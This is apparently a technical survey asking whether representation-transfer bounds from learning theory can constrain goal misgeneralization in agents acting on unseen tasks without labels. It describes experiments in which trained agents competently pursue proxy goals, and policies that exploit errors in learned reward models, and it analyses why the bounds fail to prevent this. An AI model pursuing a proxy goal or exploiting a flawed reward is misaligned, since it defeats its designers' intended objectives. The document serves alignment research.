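# Do Representation-Transfer Bounds Constrain the Goal an Agent Pursues on Unseen Tasks?

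## What are representation-transfer bounds and goal misgeneralization?

Representation-transfer bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory. They put an upper limit on a model's error on a new task after it has trained on several other tasks and seen a few examples of the new one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for something its designers did not want. Both subjects concern what a system carries from training into a new task, which raises the question of whether the theorems could rule out the failure.

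Suppose an apple picker has worked in a dozen orchards and learned to notice colour, firmness and how easily the stem comes away. Each foreman had a slightly different standard, such as firmer fruit for cold storage or riper fruit for cider, but in every orchard the apples turned red as they ripened. The picker then moves to an orchard where the fruit reddens a month before it ripens. If the foreman there spends five minutes at the first tree, accepting some apples and rejecting others, the picker will soon learn the new standard, because the picker already knows how to judge the fruit's colour, firmness and stem. If nobody is there, the picker will probably go by colour and pick unripe apples much faster than a beginner could.

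### Tasks, representations and heads

In supervised learning, a task is to predict a target from each input. A labelled example pairs an input with its correct target, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. A loss function scores each prediction against the correct target, and lower is better. A predictor's risk is its average loss over all the inputs it could receive, including those nobody has collected yet.

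When the target is partly random, even the best predictor has a risk above zero. Theorists therefore usually work with excess risk, which is how much higher a predictor's average loss is than that of the best possible predictor. The meaning of "best possible" varies slightly between papers. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the best predictor within the class under study. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) uses the rule that actually generated the data, but it also assumes that the class contains this rule, so the difference does not matter there.

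Nobody can compute a risk directly, since it is an average over inputs that mostly lie in the future. A generalization bound is an inequality that limits the risk in terms of quantities one can calculate or control, and it holds with high probability over the draw of the training examples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a typical bound, which adds the error on the training set to a penalty for the size of the class of predictors. A larger class fits the training data better but has a larger penalty, and more examples shrink the penalty. Ordinary bounds of this kind assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

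Several tasks can share one representation, written h, which is a function that turns a raw input x into a short list of features. Each task also has its own task head, written f, a small function that turns those features into a prediction, so the complete prediction is f(h(x)). The picker's trained eye and hand correspond to h, and a particular foreman's standard corresponds to f. Engineers used this approach for years before the theory was developed. They took a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only its last layers for a new purpose.

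Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse this practice as a two-stage procedure. First, the learner uses n labelled examples from each of t training tasks to choose one representation and t heads that together give the lowest average loss on all the examples. Then, for a new task with m fresh labelled examples, the learner keeps the representation fixed and chooses the head that fits those examples best. This second stage, called refitting the head, saves data because the learner has to find only f, instead of both h and f, and f is usually much simpler than h (in many analyses it is just a weighted sum of the features).

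A representation-transfer bound is an upper limit on the learner's remaining excess risk on a new task after refitting the head. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) notes that such a bound is meaningful only if the training tasks are somehow informative about the new one. To ensure this, Tripuraneni and colleagues require task diversity, meaning that the training tasks together exercise every part of the representation that the new task could need.

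### Policies, rewards and regret

Goal misgeneralization comes from a different branch of machine learning, reinforcement learning. There, an agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated room or a real one. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each next state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it.

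The reward function guides the adjustment by assigning a number to what happens at each step. In the textbook formulation of *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the aim of training is a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the sum of rewards. Many authors discount this sum, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

A reward only grades the action the agent took, unlike a label, which contains the right answer, so the agent has to find out by trial which other action would have earned more.

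Researchers often measure an agent's regret, which is the return of the best policy in an environment minus the return of the agent's policy there. Return alone can be low because the agent did badly or because no policy could have done better, and regret separates these cases. If the cheese in a mouse's maze is walled off, every policy has zero return and zero regret. If the mouse can reach the cheese but walks past it, its regret is large. Regret is analogous to a predictor's excess risk, since both measure the shortfall from the best achievable performance. This similarity is one reason to hope that a bound on one might yield a bound on the other.

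### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defined the failure and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of that reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′. In one of the paper's video games, the agent ran skilfully past the coin it had been trained to collect. R is the intended goal, meaning the reward the designer wants the agent to pursue. R′ is a proxy goal if it favours the same behaviour as R in most of training. For the picker, "ripe" was the intended goal and "red" was the proxy.

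Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered past every obstacle to follow it and received a heavily negative reward. An agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at navigating made its result worse.

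The reward in this experiment was correct throughout training, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from the better-known problem of an agent exploiting a faulty reward written by its designer. The training signal of Shah and colleagues never favoured following a partner for its own sake, but it did not penalize this either, because the partner was always right.

The two groups define the failure somewhat differently. Langosco and colleagues ask whether a policy's path through the environment is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a "device" following a fixed rule with no aim. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. On a small grid, a policy that walked reliably to the square where the target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorized a single route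 and behaved randomly off it had a probability of 0.07. A policy that always found the target also scored 0.9999, as it should, because the comparison detects whether a policy pursues a goal, and only low reward shows that the goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without rewards, such as language models. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do the task well there. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, that its behaviour there not fit the intended goal, and that it fit some other goal. The earlier definition did not include the capability requirement, which is a sensible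 addition because an agent that could not have done the intended task has a problem of skill, whatever goal it appears to pursue.

Neither definition sets a threshold for how badly the agent must perform on the original objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. The more recent definition by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is stricter about skill, since it requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective in training and optimal for some other objective in the new situations. But it requires only that the agent be "very suboptimal" by the original objective, without giving a number. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measure the shortfall as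 regret. They fix a constant C and look for environments where a policy that is optimal for the proxy can have regret greater than C on the intended goal. A theorem could bound this regret.

### What it means to act "as if"

An agent's carried-over objective is the reward function it behaves as if it were maximizing when it meets a new task without feedback. Saying that an agent has such an objective means that its observed behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. It implies nothing about the agent's inner workings. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one, and Langosco and colleagues also use "goal" for the pattern of behaviour.

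This way of speaking goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure. They model how an agent pursuing a given goal would act at every level of competence, pick the level that best predicts the system, and calculate how much better this prediction is than a random guess. A mouse with two possible moves that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, on a scale from 0 for random movement to 0.69 for a mouse that never errs. Doubling the reward for cheese rightly leaves the score unchanged, since the best behaviour is still the same. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows how strongly the cheese governs the mouse's movements, and their direction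 has to be checked separately.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such numbers describe how well a formal model fits a system, and that there is no objective fact about the goal for them to measure. Part of their argument is that a mouse's recorded behaviour may be equally consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the list of candidates has no natural end. This is a strong objection to speaking of *the* goal of an agent, but a weaker one to bounding the damage, because a policy's regret under the intended goal is a definite quantity even if five different proxies describe the policy equally well. We still need to attribute a goal for one purpose, which is to tell a competent agent with the wrong aim from an incompetent one.

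### The question

An agent acts zero-shot on a new task if it acts without labelled examples or rewards from that task, though it may still receive a description, such as an instruction or a picture of the desired result. Goal misgeneralization is mainly a concern about such agents. The spheres experiment shows that an agent can be in this position in practice even when feedback exists, since the agent could observe its own negative rewards but its trained behaviour made no use of them. The learner in the transfer theorems, by contrast, receives fresh labelled examples and follows a procedure that specifies how to use them.

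Shah and colleagues propose that a model is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it good at the task. For prediction tasks, a representation-transfer bound establishes something very close to this. A favourable bound is therefore evidence that a skill will carry over to a new task, but goal misgeneralization is a failure that occurs when the skill does carry over.

The question is whether diversity among the training tasks can also limit the regret, under the intended goal, of an agent that nobody corrects. In the orchard example, the theorems cover a picker who has had five minutes with the foreman, but the worry is about one who starts work alone.

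## What does a task-diversity bound promise?

For the picker who has had five minutes with the new foreman, a task-diversity bound depends on how much the earlier orchards had to teach and how many apples the foreman has judged. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved the version on which much later work builds. Without constants and logarithms, and for models with a fixed number of parameters, it is

excess risk on the new task ≤ (1/ν) · √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt)) + √(C(F) / m)

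C(H) measures the size of the class of representations the learner has to search, and C(F) measures the size of the class of heads. Both are roughly parameter counts. The learner has n labelled examples from each of t training tasks and m examples from the new task. The number ν measures the strength of the task diversity, and a larger ν makes the bound smaller.

A learner starting the new task from scratch would have a bound of about √((C(H) + C(F)) / m). With transfer, C(H) is divided by nt, the number of old examples, instead of by m.

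### Measuring features that nobody observes

The learner never sees the true features. The foreman told the picker only whether an apple was acceptable, not how firm it was. The proof therefore needs a measure of how close a learned representation ĥ is to the true one, h*, based only on task losses. Tripuraneni and colleagues define two such distances.

The task-averaged representation difference takes the training tasks one at a time. For each task it looks for the head that works best on top of ĥ, and records how much higher the expected loss still is than with the true head and the true representation. It then averages these gaps over the t tasks:

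d_avg(ĥ; h*) = (1/t) · Σⱼ inf_f E[ ℓ(f(ĥ(x)), y) − ℓ(fⱼ*(h*(x)), y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, E is the average over the inputs and labels of task j, fⱼ* is that task's true head, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value any head f in the class can reach.

The worst-case representation difference records the same gap for new tasks. It considers a whole set F₀ of heads that a new task might have, and keeps the largest gap:

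d_worst(ĥ; h*) = sup over f₀ in F₀ of inf_f E[ ℓ(f(ĥ(x)), y) − ℓ(f₀(h*(x)), y) ]

Training can push d_avg down, but the error on a new task depends on d_worst. Task diversity connects them. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse over F₀ if, for every representation h′ in the class,

d_worst(h′; h*) ≤ d_avg(h′; h*) / ν + ε

If ν is 0.2, a representation that adds an average of 0.01 to the loss on the training tasks can add at most 0.05 + ε to the loss on a new task. The inequality must hold for every h′ because nobody knows in advance which representation training will select. The ε term allows for new tasks that the training tasks only approximately prepare for, and more data does not remove it.

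The condition fails when a new task depends on a feature that no training task used. Suppose no foreman had ever cared how easily the stem comes away. A picker who knew nothing useful about stems would have done as well as anyone in every orchard, so d_avg would be zero for that picker's representation. If a new foreman cared only about stems, d_worst would be large, and no positive ν could satisfy the inequality with a small ε.

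In both definitions the infimum over heads comes after the choice of task, so the head can suit that task and compensate for the quirks of ĥ. If the picker's hand registers firm apples as soft and soft apples as firm, the difference is still zero, because a head can reverse the scale. A small d_worst therefore means that a good head for the new task exists, but someone still has to find it. The heads learned in training do not affect d_worst.

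### Three theorems

Theorem 1 bounds d_avg after the first stage of the procedure. The candidates in that stage include the true representation and heads, so the learner's choice fits the nt training examples at least as well as they do. Its expected loss can be much higher than theirs only if the training loss is a poor estimate of the expected loss for some candidate. How large this error can be depends on the Gaussian complexity of the class, which measures how closely its functions can match random noise at the data points. A class that can match any noise can also fit chance patterns in the sample.

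Tripuraneni and colleagues then prove a chain rule that splits this complexity into a representation term and a head term. The representation term shrinks with all nt examples, like √(C(H)/(nt)), but the head term shrinks only with n, like √(C(F)/n), because each head learns only from its own task.

Theorem 2 covers the second stage, refitting the head, and holds for any representation. The proof compares the learner's head with the best head for ĥ, and then compares that best head with the truth. The best head falls short of the truth by at most d_worst. The learner's head falls short of the best one by something of order √(C(F)/m), because the learner has to choose it using m fresh examples.

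Theorem 3 combines Theorems 1 and 2 with the diversity condition and adds no new statistical argument. Theorem 2 bounds the risk by d_worst plus a term for learning the head, the diversity condition bounds d_worst by d_avg/ν + ε, and Theorem 1 bounds d_avg. The bounds in Theorems 1 and 2 can each fail with probability up to δ over the draw of the examples, so the combined bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

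The bound depends on several assumptions. In every task, including the new one, the labels depend on the input only through the same true representation h*. The classes that the learner searches contain h* and all the true heads, a condition called realizability. The loss is bounded, and a small change in a prediction changes it only slightly. Similarly, a small change in the features changes a head's output only slightly. The learner also has to find the best fit in each stage, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

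The strictest assumption is that inputs in every task come from the same distribution, so tasks differ only in how the inputs are labeled. The orchard where fruit reddens a month early violates this assumption because it is full of red, hard apples, which the picker has rarely seen. The theorem in this form does not cover the picker there, even with the foreman present.

### The linear case in numbers

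Theorem 4 gives the bound for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The input x is a list of d numbers. The representation compresses x to r features, each a weighted sum of those numbers, and the head is a list α of r weights that turns the features into a probability.

Diversity has a concrete meaning here. Take any direction in the r-dimensional space of features, and average over the training tasks the squared weight that their heads put on it. The value for the most neglected direction is ν (up to a constant factor). If the heads leave out some direction entirely, ν is zero. Under this condition Theorem 4 gives, again without constants and logarithms,

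excess risk ≤ (1/ν) · (√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m)

Learning the new task alone gives about √(d/m).

Suppose there are d = 100 inputs, r = 5 features, t = 100 training tasks with n = 100,000 examples each, ν = 0.2, and m = 500 examples of the new task. The representation contributes √(2,500/10,000,000), or about 0.016, and the training heads contribute √(5/100,000), or about 0.007. Dividing their sum by 0.2 gives 0.114. The new head adds √(5/500) = 0.1, for a total of about 0.21. Learning the new task from its 500 examples alone gives √(100/500), or about 0.45.

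If every head has length one, ν can be at most 0.2 in this example, because the squared weights of each head add up to one and the direction with the least weight, out of five, can get at most a fifth on average. So a ν of 0.2 describes perfectly balanced training tasks. If the tasks put only a quarter of that weight on one direction, ν falls to 0.05 and the bound at m = 500 rises to 0.56, which is worse than learning alone. The two are equal when ν is about 0.066.

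| Fresh examples m | Transfer, ν = 0.2 | Transfer, ν = 0.05 | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.46 | 4.47 |

A predictor that assigns probability one half to every label always has a logistic loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its excess risk cannot be higher than that, so a bound above 0.69 guarantees nothing beyond what this predictor achieves without knowing anything about the task. By this measure, the bound for learning alone becomes informative at about 210 examples, and the bound for transfer from balanced tasks at about 15. With fewer examples than that, the transfer bound gives little information even with perfect diversity, and with no examples (m = 0) its last term is infinite. Theorem 4 also requires m to be at least a constant multiple of r.

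Above roughly 4,600 fresh examples, learning alone has the lower bound. The 0.114 that comes from the imperfect representation remains however many examples the learner gets, because the learner keeps the representation fixed.

In the formula, diversity is also different from the number of tasks. Spreading the same ten million examples over 1,000 tasks instead of 100, with ν still at 0.2, raises the bound at m = 500 from 0.21 to 0.29 because each training head has fewer examples to learn from. More tasks help only if they add data or use a direction that the other tasks neglect.

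These figures are good for comparisons but should not be read as predictions. They omit the constant of 4,096 and the logarithm of nt that appear in the written-out version of Theorem 1. Including these factors would put every transfer bound in the table far above 0.69. The theorem describes how error scales with the size of the problem, and the actual error is probably much smaller than the literal bound.

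Theorem 5 of the same paper keeps linear heads but lets the representation be a deep neural network, with the same definition of ν. Theorem 6 allows curved heads on a single feature, but narrows the set F₀ to mixtures of the training heads and heads within a distance ε of such a mixture. It gives no guarantee for a new task whose head is outside that set.

### From a random supply of tasks to diverse ones

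Jonathan Baxter gave the first bounds of this kind for general models in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). He assumed that the training tasks and the new task are all drawn at random from a common source, called an environment. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes kept this assumption in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (2016) and obtained a bound of order 1/√t + 1/√m, where t is the number of training tasks and m is the number of examples from the new task. The bound does not depend on n, the number of examples per training task, because more examples of the same tasks do not enlarge the sample of tasks. The 1/√t term cannot be improved within this framework.

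This result didn't fit practice, where engineers usually have a few training tasks with a great deal of data in each, and transfer works well. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem by replacing the environment with a diversity condition and a common distribution of inputs, so that the error fell with all nt examples. A companion paper on linear representations by Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan did the same that year. Both papers cover only squared loss with linear heads, where the general definition of diversity above reduces exactly to theirs.

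A bound based on an environment limits the average error over new tasks from the same source, so it allows very large errors on rare tasks. A diversity bound covers every task in F₀, including the worst one. This makes it more useful to anyone worried about rare failures, but its condition is harder to check because ν depends on the true heads, which nobody observes.

*Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* offers a partial remedy by estimating, for a given representation, the ratio between the average gap on the training tasks and the gap on the new one. The estimate converges to the right value when the data contain no noise. But it uses labelled examples of the new task, so it can measure diversity only for a task that one has already begun to learn.

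### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work removed many of the restrictions. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, let the training tasks and the new task use different kinds of head. If the training heads are diverse for their own class, they are also diverse for a new task with a deeper network as its head, which fits the common practice of adding layers for a harder problem. Diversity may not carry over to a new task with a simpler head. In their example, the training heads are linear, while the new task uses the features directly with no adjustable head. Even with infinite, noise-free training data, the learner cannot tell the true features from a rotated copy, and some error remains because the new task has no head that could undo the rotation.

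Xu and Tewari also found that nonlinear training heads can greatly increase the number of training tasks needed for diversity. When the heads are small neural networks, that number grows at least like 2 to the power of the number of features, which is roughly 32 tasks for five features and about a quadrillion for fifty. A single training task with many outputs can provide as much diversity as many separate tasks, which helps explain why ImageNet, one task with many categories, gives such useful features. Their theory assumes perfect fitting, but in simulations, networks trained by ordinary gradient descent behaved in much the same way.

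*Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* drops the assumption that all tasks have identical inputs. It measures diversity as the product of how well the training heads cover the new head and how well the training inputs cover the new inputs. If the new task's inputs never occurred in training, there is no guarantee, even if the heads are identical. The paper also allows examples that depend on one another, as successive moments in a control problem do. When there are many tasks, it lowers the number of examples needed per training task from the order of d to the order of r. The learner still needs a number of labelled examples of the new task at least proportional to r.

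The same paper tested the theory on a control problem. Networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart from camera images, by imitating expert controllers for carts and poles of various weights and lengths. For a new system, some networks kept the shared representation and refitted only the last layer, while others learned everything from the new demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the refitted networks did better on all three measures, including how often the pole stayed up for the whole trial. They stopped improving soon after the new system had more than the 10 demonstrations provided for each training system.

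In *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to diffusion models, which generate a sample, such as an image, to fit a condition, such as a line of text. The shared representation encodes the condition, and the diversity assumption has the same form as before. They also give an environment version of the bound for people who cannot verify diversity, and its leading term again shrinks only as the number of training tasks grows.

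One of Cheng and colleagues' applications comes close to a bound on regret. A diffusion model learns to imitate experts in several environments with different dynamics and rewards, then receives m expert demonstrations in a new environment. They bound the difference in return between the new expert and the imitator. If the expert is optimal, that difference is the imitator's regret. So a diversity condition can limit regret on an unseen control task if the model is given demonstrations of optimal behaviour on that task.

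The bound is weak, though. Its main term shrinks like m^(−1/(dₐ + dₛ + 9)), where m is the number of demonstrations and dₐ and dₛ are the dimensions of the actions and features. With two-dimensional actions and five features, halving that term takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many demonstrations, and the training tasks need enough data to keep pace.

### Does any recent work do without labels?

Most of the theory published in 2026 still assumes labelled examples from the new task. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) extends diversity to models that predict how a whole distribution evolves, with applications to dynamical systems. Its guarantee for a new task bounds the error caused by freezing the representation, but not the additional error from fitting the new task with finite data. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) treats diversity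 as a question of whether the data determine the representation. One of its sufficient conditions requires every input that can occur in the new task to be possible in the old one. It also requires that a suitable new head exist, which is another form of the infimum.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies systems that, like language models, pick up a task from examples in their prompt. Diverse training speeds up learning in these systems and lets them handle inputs that had zero probability in training. They don't refit a head in a separate step, but they still receive labelled examples in the prompt. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) likewise says that shared representations are meant for adapting from a few examples.

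Two papers give bounds that don't require labels for the new task, but they rely on other assumptions. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) studies models that learn to match two kinds of data, such as pictures and captions. Such a model can classify a picture by comparing it with captions typical of each class, without labelled pictures from the new task. The paper bounds the classification error in terms of the excess pretraining risk, if the data satisfy a conditional-independence assumption. The learner still receives information about the new task through the captions for each class.

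*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that labelled data from several domains and unlabelled inputs from a new one can determine how the new domain's labels depend on its inputs, if the relevant label distributions from all the domains lie on a common low-dimensional surface. In the orchard, a picker could notice that the crop as a whole had an unusual mix of colour and firmness, and work out the new relation between colour and ripeness from the way earlier orchards had differed. This requires the earlier orchards to have differed in the relevant way. The result also assumes that every domain has the same target, whereas a new task may have a different one.

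*When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) shows that when datasets differ in how much they reveal about the target, it can be impossible for a learner who does not know which ones are useful to match one who does, even if the same classifier is optimal for every task. Sharing an optimal classifier is a stronger similarity than sharing a representation, so similarity between tasks does not by itself make all the extra data usable.

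*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained networks to compute between 1 and 16 properties of permutations, which are reorderings of a list, then tested the same networks with and without labels on properties left out of training. To test the representation, the researchers fitted probes, small predictors trained with labels on the network's internal features, much like refitted heads. Probe scores generally rose with the number of training properties but dipped slightly between 8 and 16.

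When the networks had to answer without labels, their average accuracy was 12.25 per cent after training on one property and 16.72 per cent after sixteen. The error ranges overlap, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 32.83 per cent. In a separate experiment with 20 tasks, the networks got every answer wrong on three unseen tasks. These are small models in an artificial setting, so the exact numbers will not carry over to large systems, but the representation improved far more than the networks' ability to use it without labels.

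## What is left of the guarantee when the new task comes without labels?

The permutation networks' poor results without labels don't contradict the transfer theorems, which limit the error of a learner who refits the head.

### A good head exists

In the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the error from choosing a head with m fresh examples includes the term 8B·√(ln(2/δ)/m), where B is the largest value the loss can take and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For δ = 0.05, this term alone exceeds B whenever m is below about 236. Below that number, the theorem as stated does not limit the error, even if the representation is perfect.

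Without labels, only d_worst still means anything, and it allows a different head for each task. An agent that cannot tell the tasks apart has to use one head for all of them, so its worst-case error depends on the same expression with the order reversed:

with labels: sup over f₀ of inf over f of (excess risk of head f on task f₀)

without labels: inf over f of sup over f₀ of (excess risk of head f on task f₀)

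Even if each possible new task has a predictor that does well on it, there may be no single predictor that does well on all of them. With labels, the learner can choose a predictor to suit the new task. Without labels, it has to use the same predictor for every task it might face. Its worst-case error is therefore at least as large without labels as with them, and task diversity bounds only the error with labels.

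An infinite bound might merely reflect a crude proof. In the linear case, though, a short calculation shows that the failure is real.

### Two tasks that look the same

Suppose training has gone as well as possible. The learned representation equals the true one, h, and the training heads cover every feature evenly, so ν is as large as it can be. The new task has head α, so its target is u(x) = αᵀh(x) plus zero-mean noise. Another possible task has head −α and target −u(x). Both tasks have the same input distribution, as the transfer theorem assumes. In the orchard, one foreman wants firm apples for storage and another wants soft ones for cider, but both pick from the same trees.

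Let g be the predictor that the learner brings to the new task. Under squared loss, its excess risk is E[(g − u)²] if the head is α and E[(g + u)²] if the head is −α. For any two numbers g and u,

((g − u)² + (g + u)²) / 2 = g² + u²

because the cross terms cancel. The mean of the two excess risks is therefore E[g²] + E[u²]. The larger of two numbers is at least their mean, so on at least one of the tasks

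excess risk ≥ E[g(x)²] + E[u(x)²] ≥ E[(αᵀh(x))²].

A predictor that always outputs zero has an excess risk of exactly E[(αᵀh(x))²] on both tasks. No predictor has a lower worst-case excess risk, and this one needs no training.

The argument holds for any g, including one that depends on all the training data, on random choices and on any number of unlabelled inputs from the new task. Those inputs have the same distribution whether the head is α or −α. A single noiseless label at an input x where u(x) is not zero would be enough to tell the two apart. Without it, the learner is missing one bit, the sign of the head, and more training tasks do not supply it.

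In the linear case, the diversity measure ν depends on the squared weights of the training heads, so replacing any head with its negative leaves ν unchanged. A set of training tasks that all reward a feature can therefore have the same ν as a set in which half the tasks reward it and half penalize it. If all the training tasks rewarded the feature, there is some reason to expect that the next task will too, but that reason comes from how often each sign occurred, which the theorem does not use.

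### The same argument for an agent

Now let an agent choose between two actions, a = +1 (pick the apple) and a = −1 (leave it). The reward is a·u(x) in one task and −a·u(x) in the other, and the best policy in either task earns E|u| on average. Let c(x) be the agent's average action on input x, so that c = 0 means a coin toss. Its regret is

E|u| − E[c·u] in one task and E|u| + E[c·u] in the other.

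The agent's regrets in the two tasks add up to 2E|u| whatever it does, so its regret is at least E|u| in at least one of them. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has a regret of exactly E|u| in both.

The table shows what happens if u is +1 for a firm apple and −1 for a soft one, with equal numbers of each.

| Picker's rule | Excess risk, firm wanted | Excess risk, soft wanted | Regret, firm wanted | Regret, soft wanted |
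|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore firmness (predict 0, toss a coin) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lean towards firm (predict u/2, follow u three times in four) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Commit to firm (predict u, always follow u) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The largest possible regret here is 2, and only an agent that judges every apple correctly can reach it. An agent that misjudged a quarter of the apples at random would have a regret of 1.5 in the soft-fruit orchard. So once the agent has committed to the wrong head, a better representation makes the outcome worse, as skilled navigation did in the spheres experiment.

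### Low prediction error and high regret

Labels do not completely solve the problem for an agent. A transfer bound limits the average error over a fixed distribution of inputs, but an agent that maximizes a learned reward chooses which inputs occur and favours those whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose the best action has a reward of 1, and a bad action with a reward of 0 appears in one in ten thousand training examples. A model that predicts every other reward correctly but predicts 1.01 for the bad action has a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The policy that maximizes this learned reward always takes the bad action and has a regret of 1.

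Write J(π) for the true average reward of a policy, Ĵ(π) for the average reward according to the model, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the one that maximizes Ĵ. For one-step choices like these,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The others are the model's average errors on the choices of π* and of π̂. If neither policy makes any choice more than C times as often as it occurs in the data, each error is at most √(C × mean squared error), so

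regret ≤ 2·√(C × mean squared error).

In the example, C is 10,000 and the bound is about 2. A representation-transfer bound can guarantee a small mean squared error, but it doesn't limit C.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a model learns a reward from the comparisons, and a policy maximizes that reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this method can fail even when the features are known exactly and the learner fits only the last layer, which corresponds to a perfect representation with a refitted head. As the number of comparisons n grows, the estimated reward converges to the true reward in the directions that the data cover. Yet in a four-action problem they construct, the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected regret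 of at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

The proposed remedy is pessimism. The learner scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, which penalizes rarely seen actions. In the same four-action problem, the regret then shrinks like 1/√n. The general guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best policy's actions, but not those of every possible action.

Many systems use a softer form of maximization, in which the policy stays close to a reference policy and multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and β is a temperature. If the model overestimates an output's reward by 1, the weight on that output grows about 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. A lower temperature therefore concentrates the policy on high rewards but amplifies the learning error. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural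 Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analysed this trade-off for a network that first learns the relevant feature and then refits its output layer. Their guarantee covers only a limited range of temperatures, which narrows when an imperfect proxy reward determines which examples get the most weight in the fitting.

One practical repair is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits the reward model, giving more weight to the labelled outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Because the method reuses old labels, it can help only where the earlier policy sometimes produced similar outputs.

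When choices have lasting consequences, a small error in the reward can lead to the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of M, and returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. The best policy then earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

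Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. On data from the best policy, it would explain about 99 per cent of the variation in reward. But the policy that maximizes it stays in the intermediate state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of failure when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and states that merely lead to reward are easy to stay in. They also prove that a standard method for learning rewards from human choices can cause it, because people often choose something for what it leads to, but the method assigns the reward to the thing itself.

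### Can unlabelled inputs narrow the choice?

The two-task argument invites an obvious reply. Real tasks do not come in mirror-image pairs designed to defeat the learner, and even unlabelled inputs might show which task the agent faces. Researchers have studied this under the name of domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled examples from a source domain but only unlabelled inputs from a target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate the standard bound, which dates from 2007:

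target error ≤ source error + ½ · (distance between the input distributions) + λ* + (a term that shrinks with more examples)

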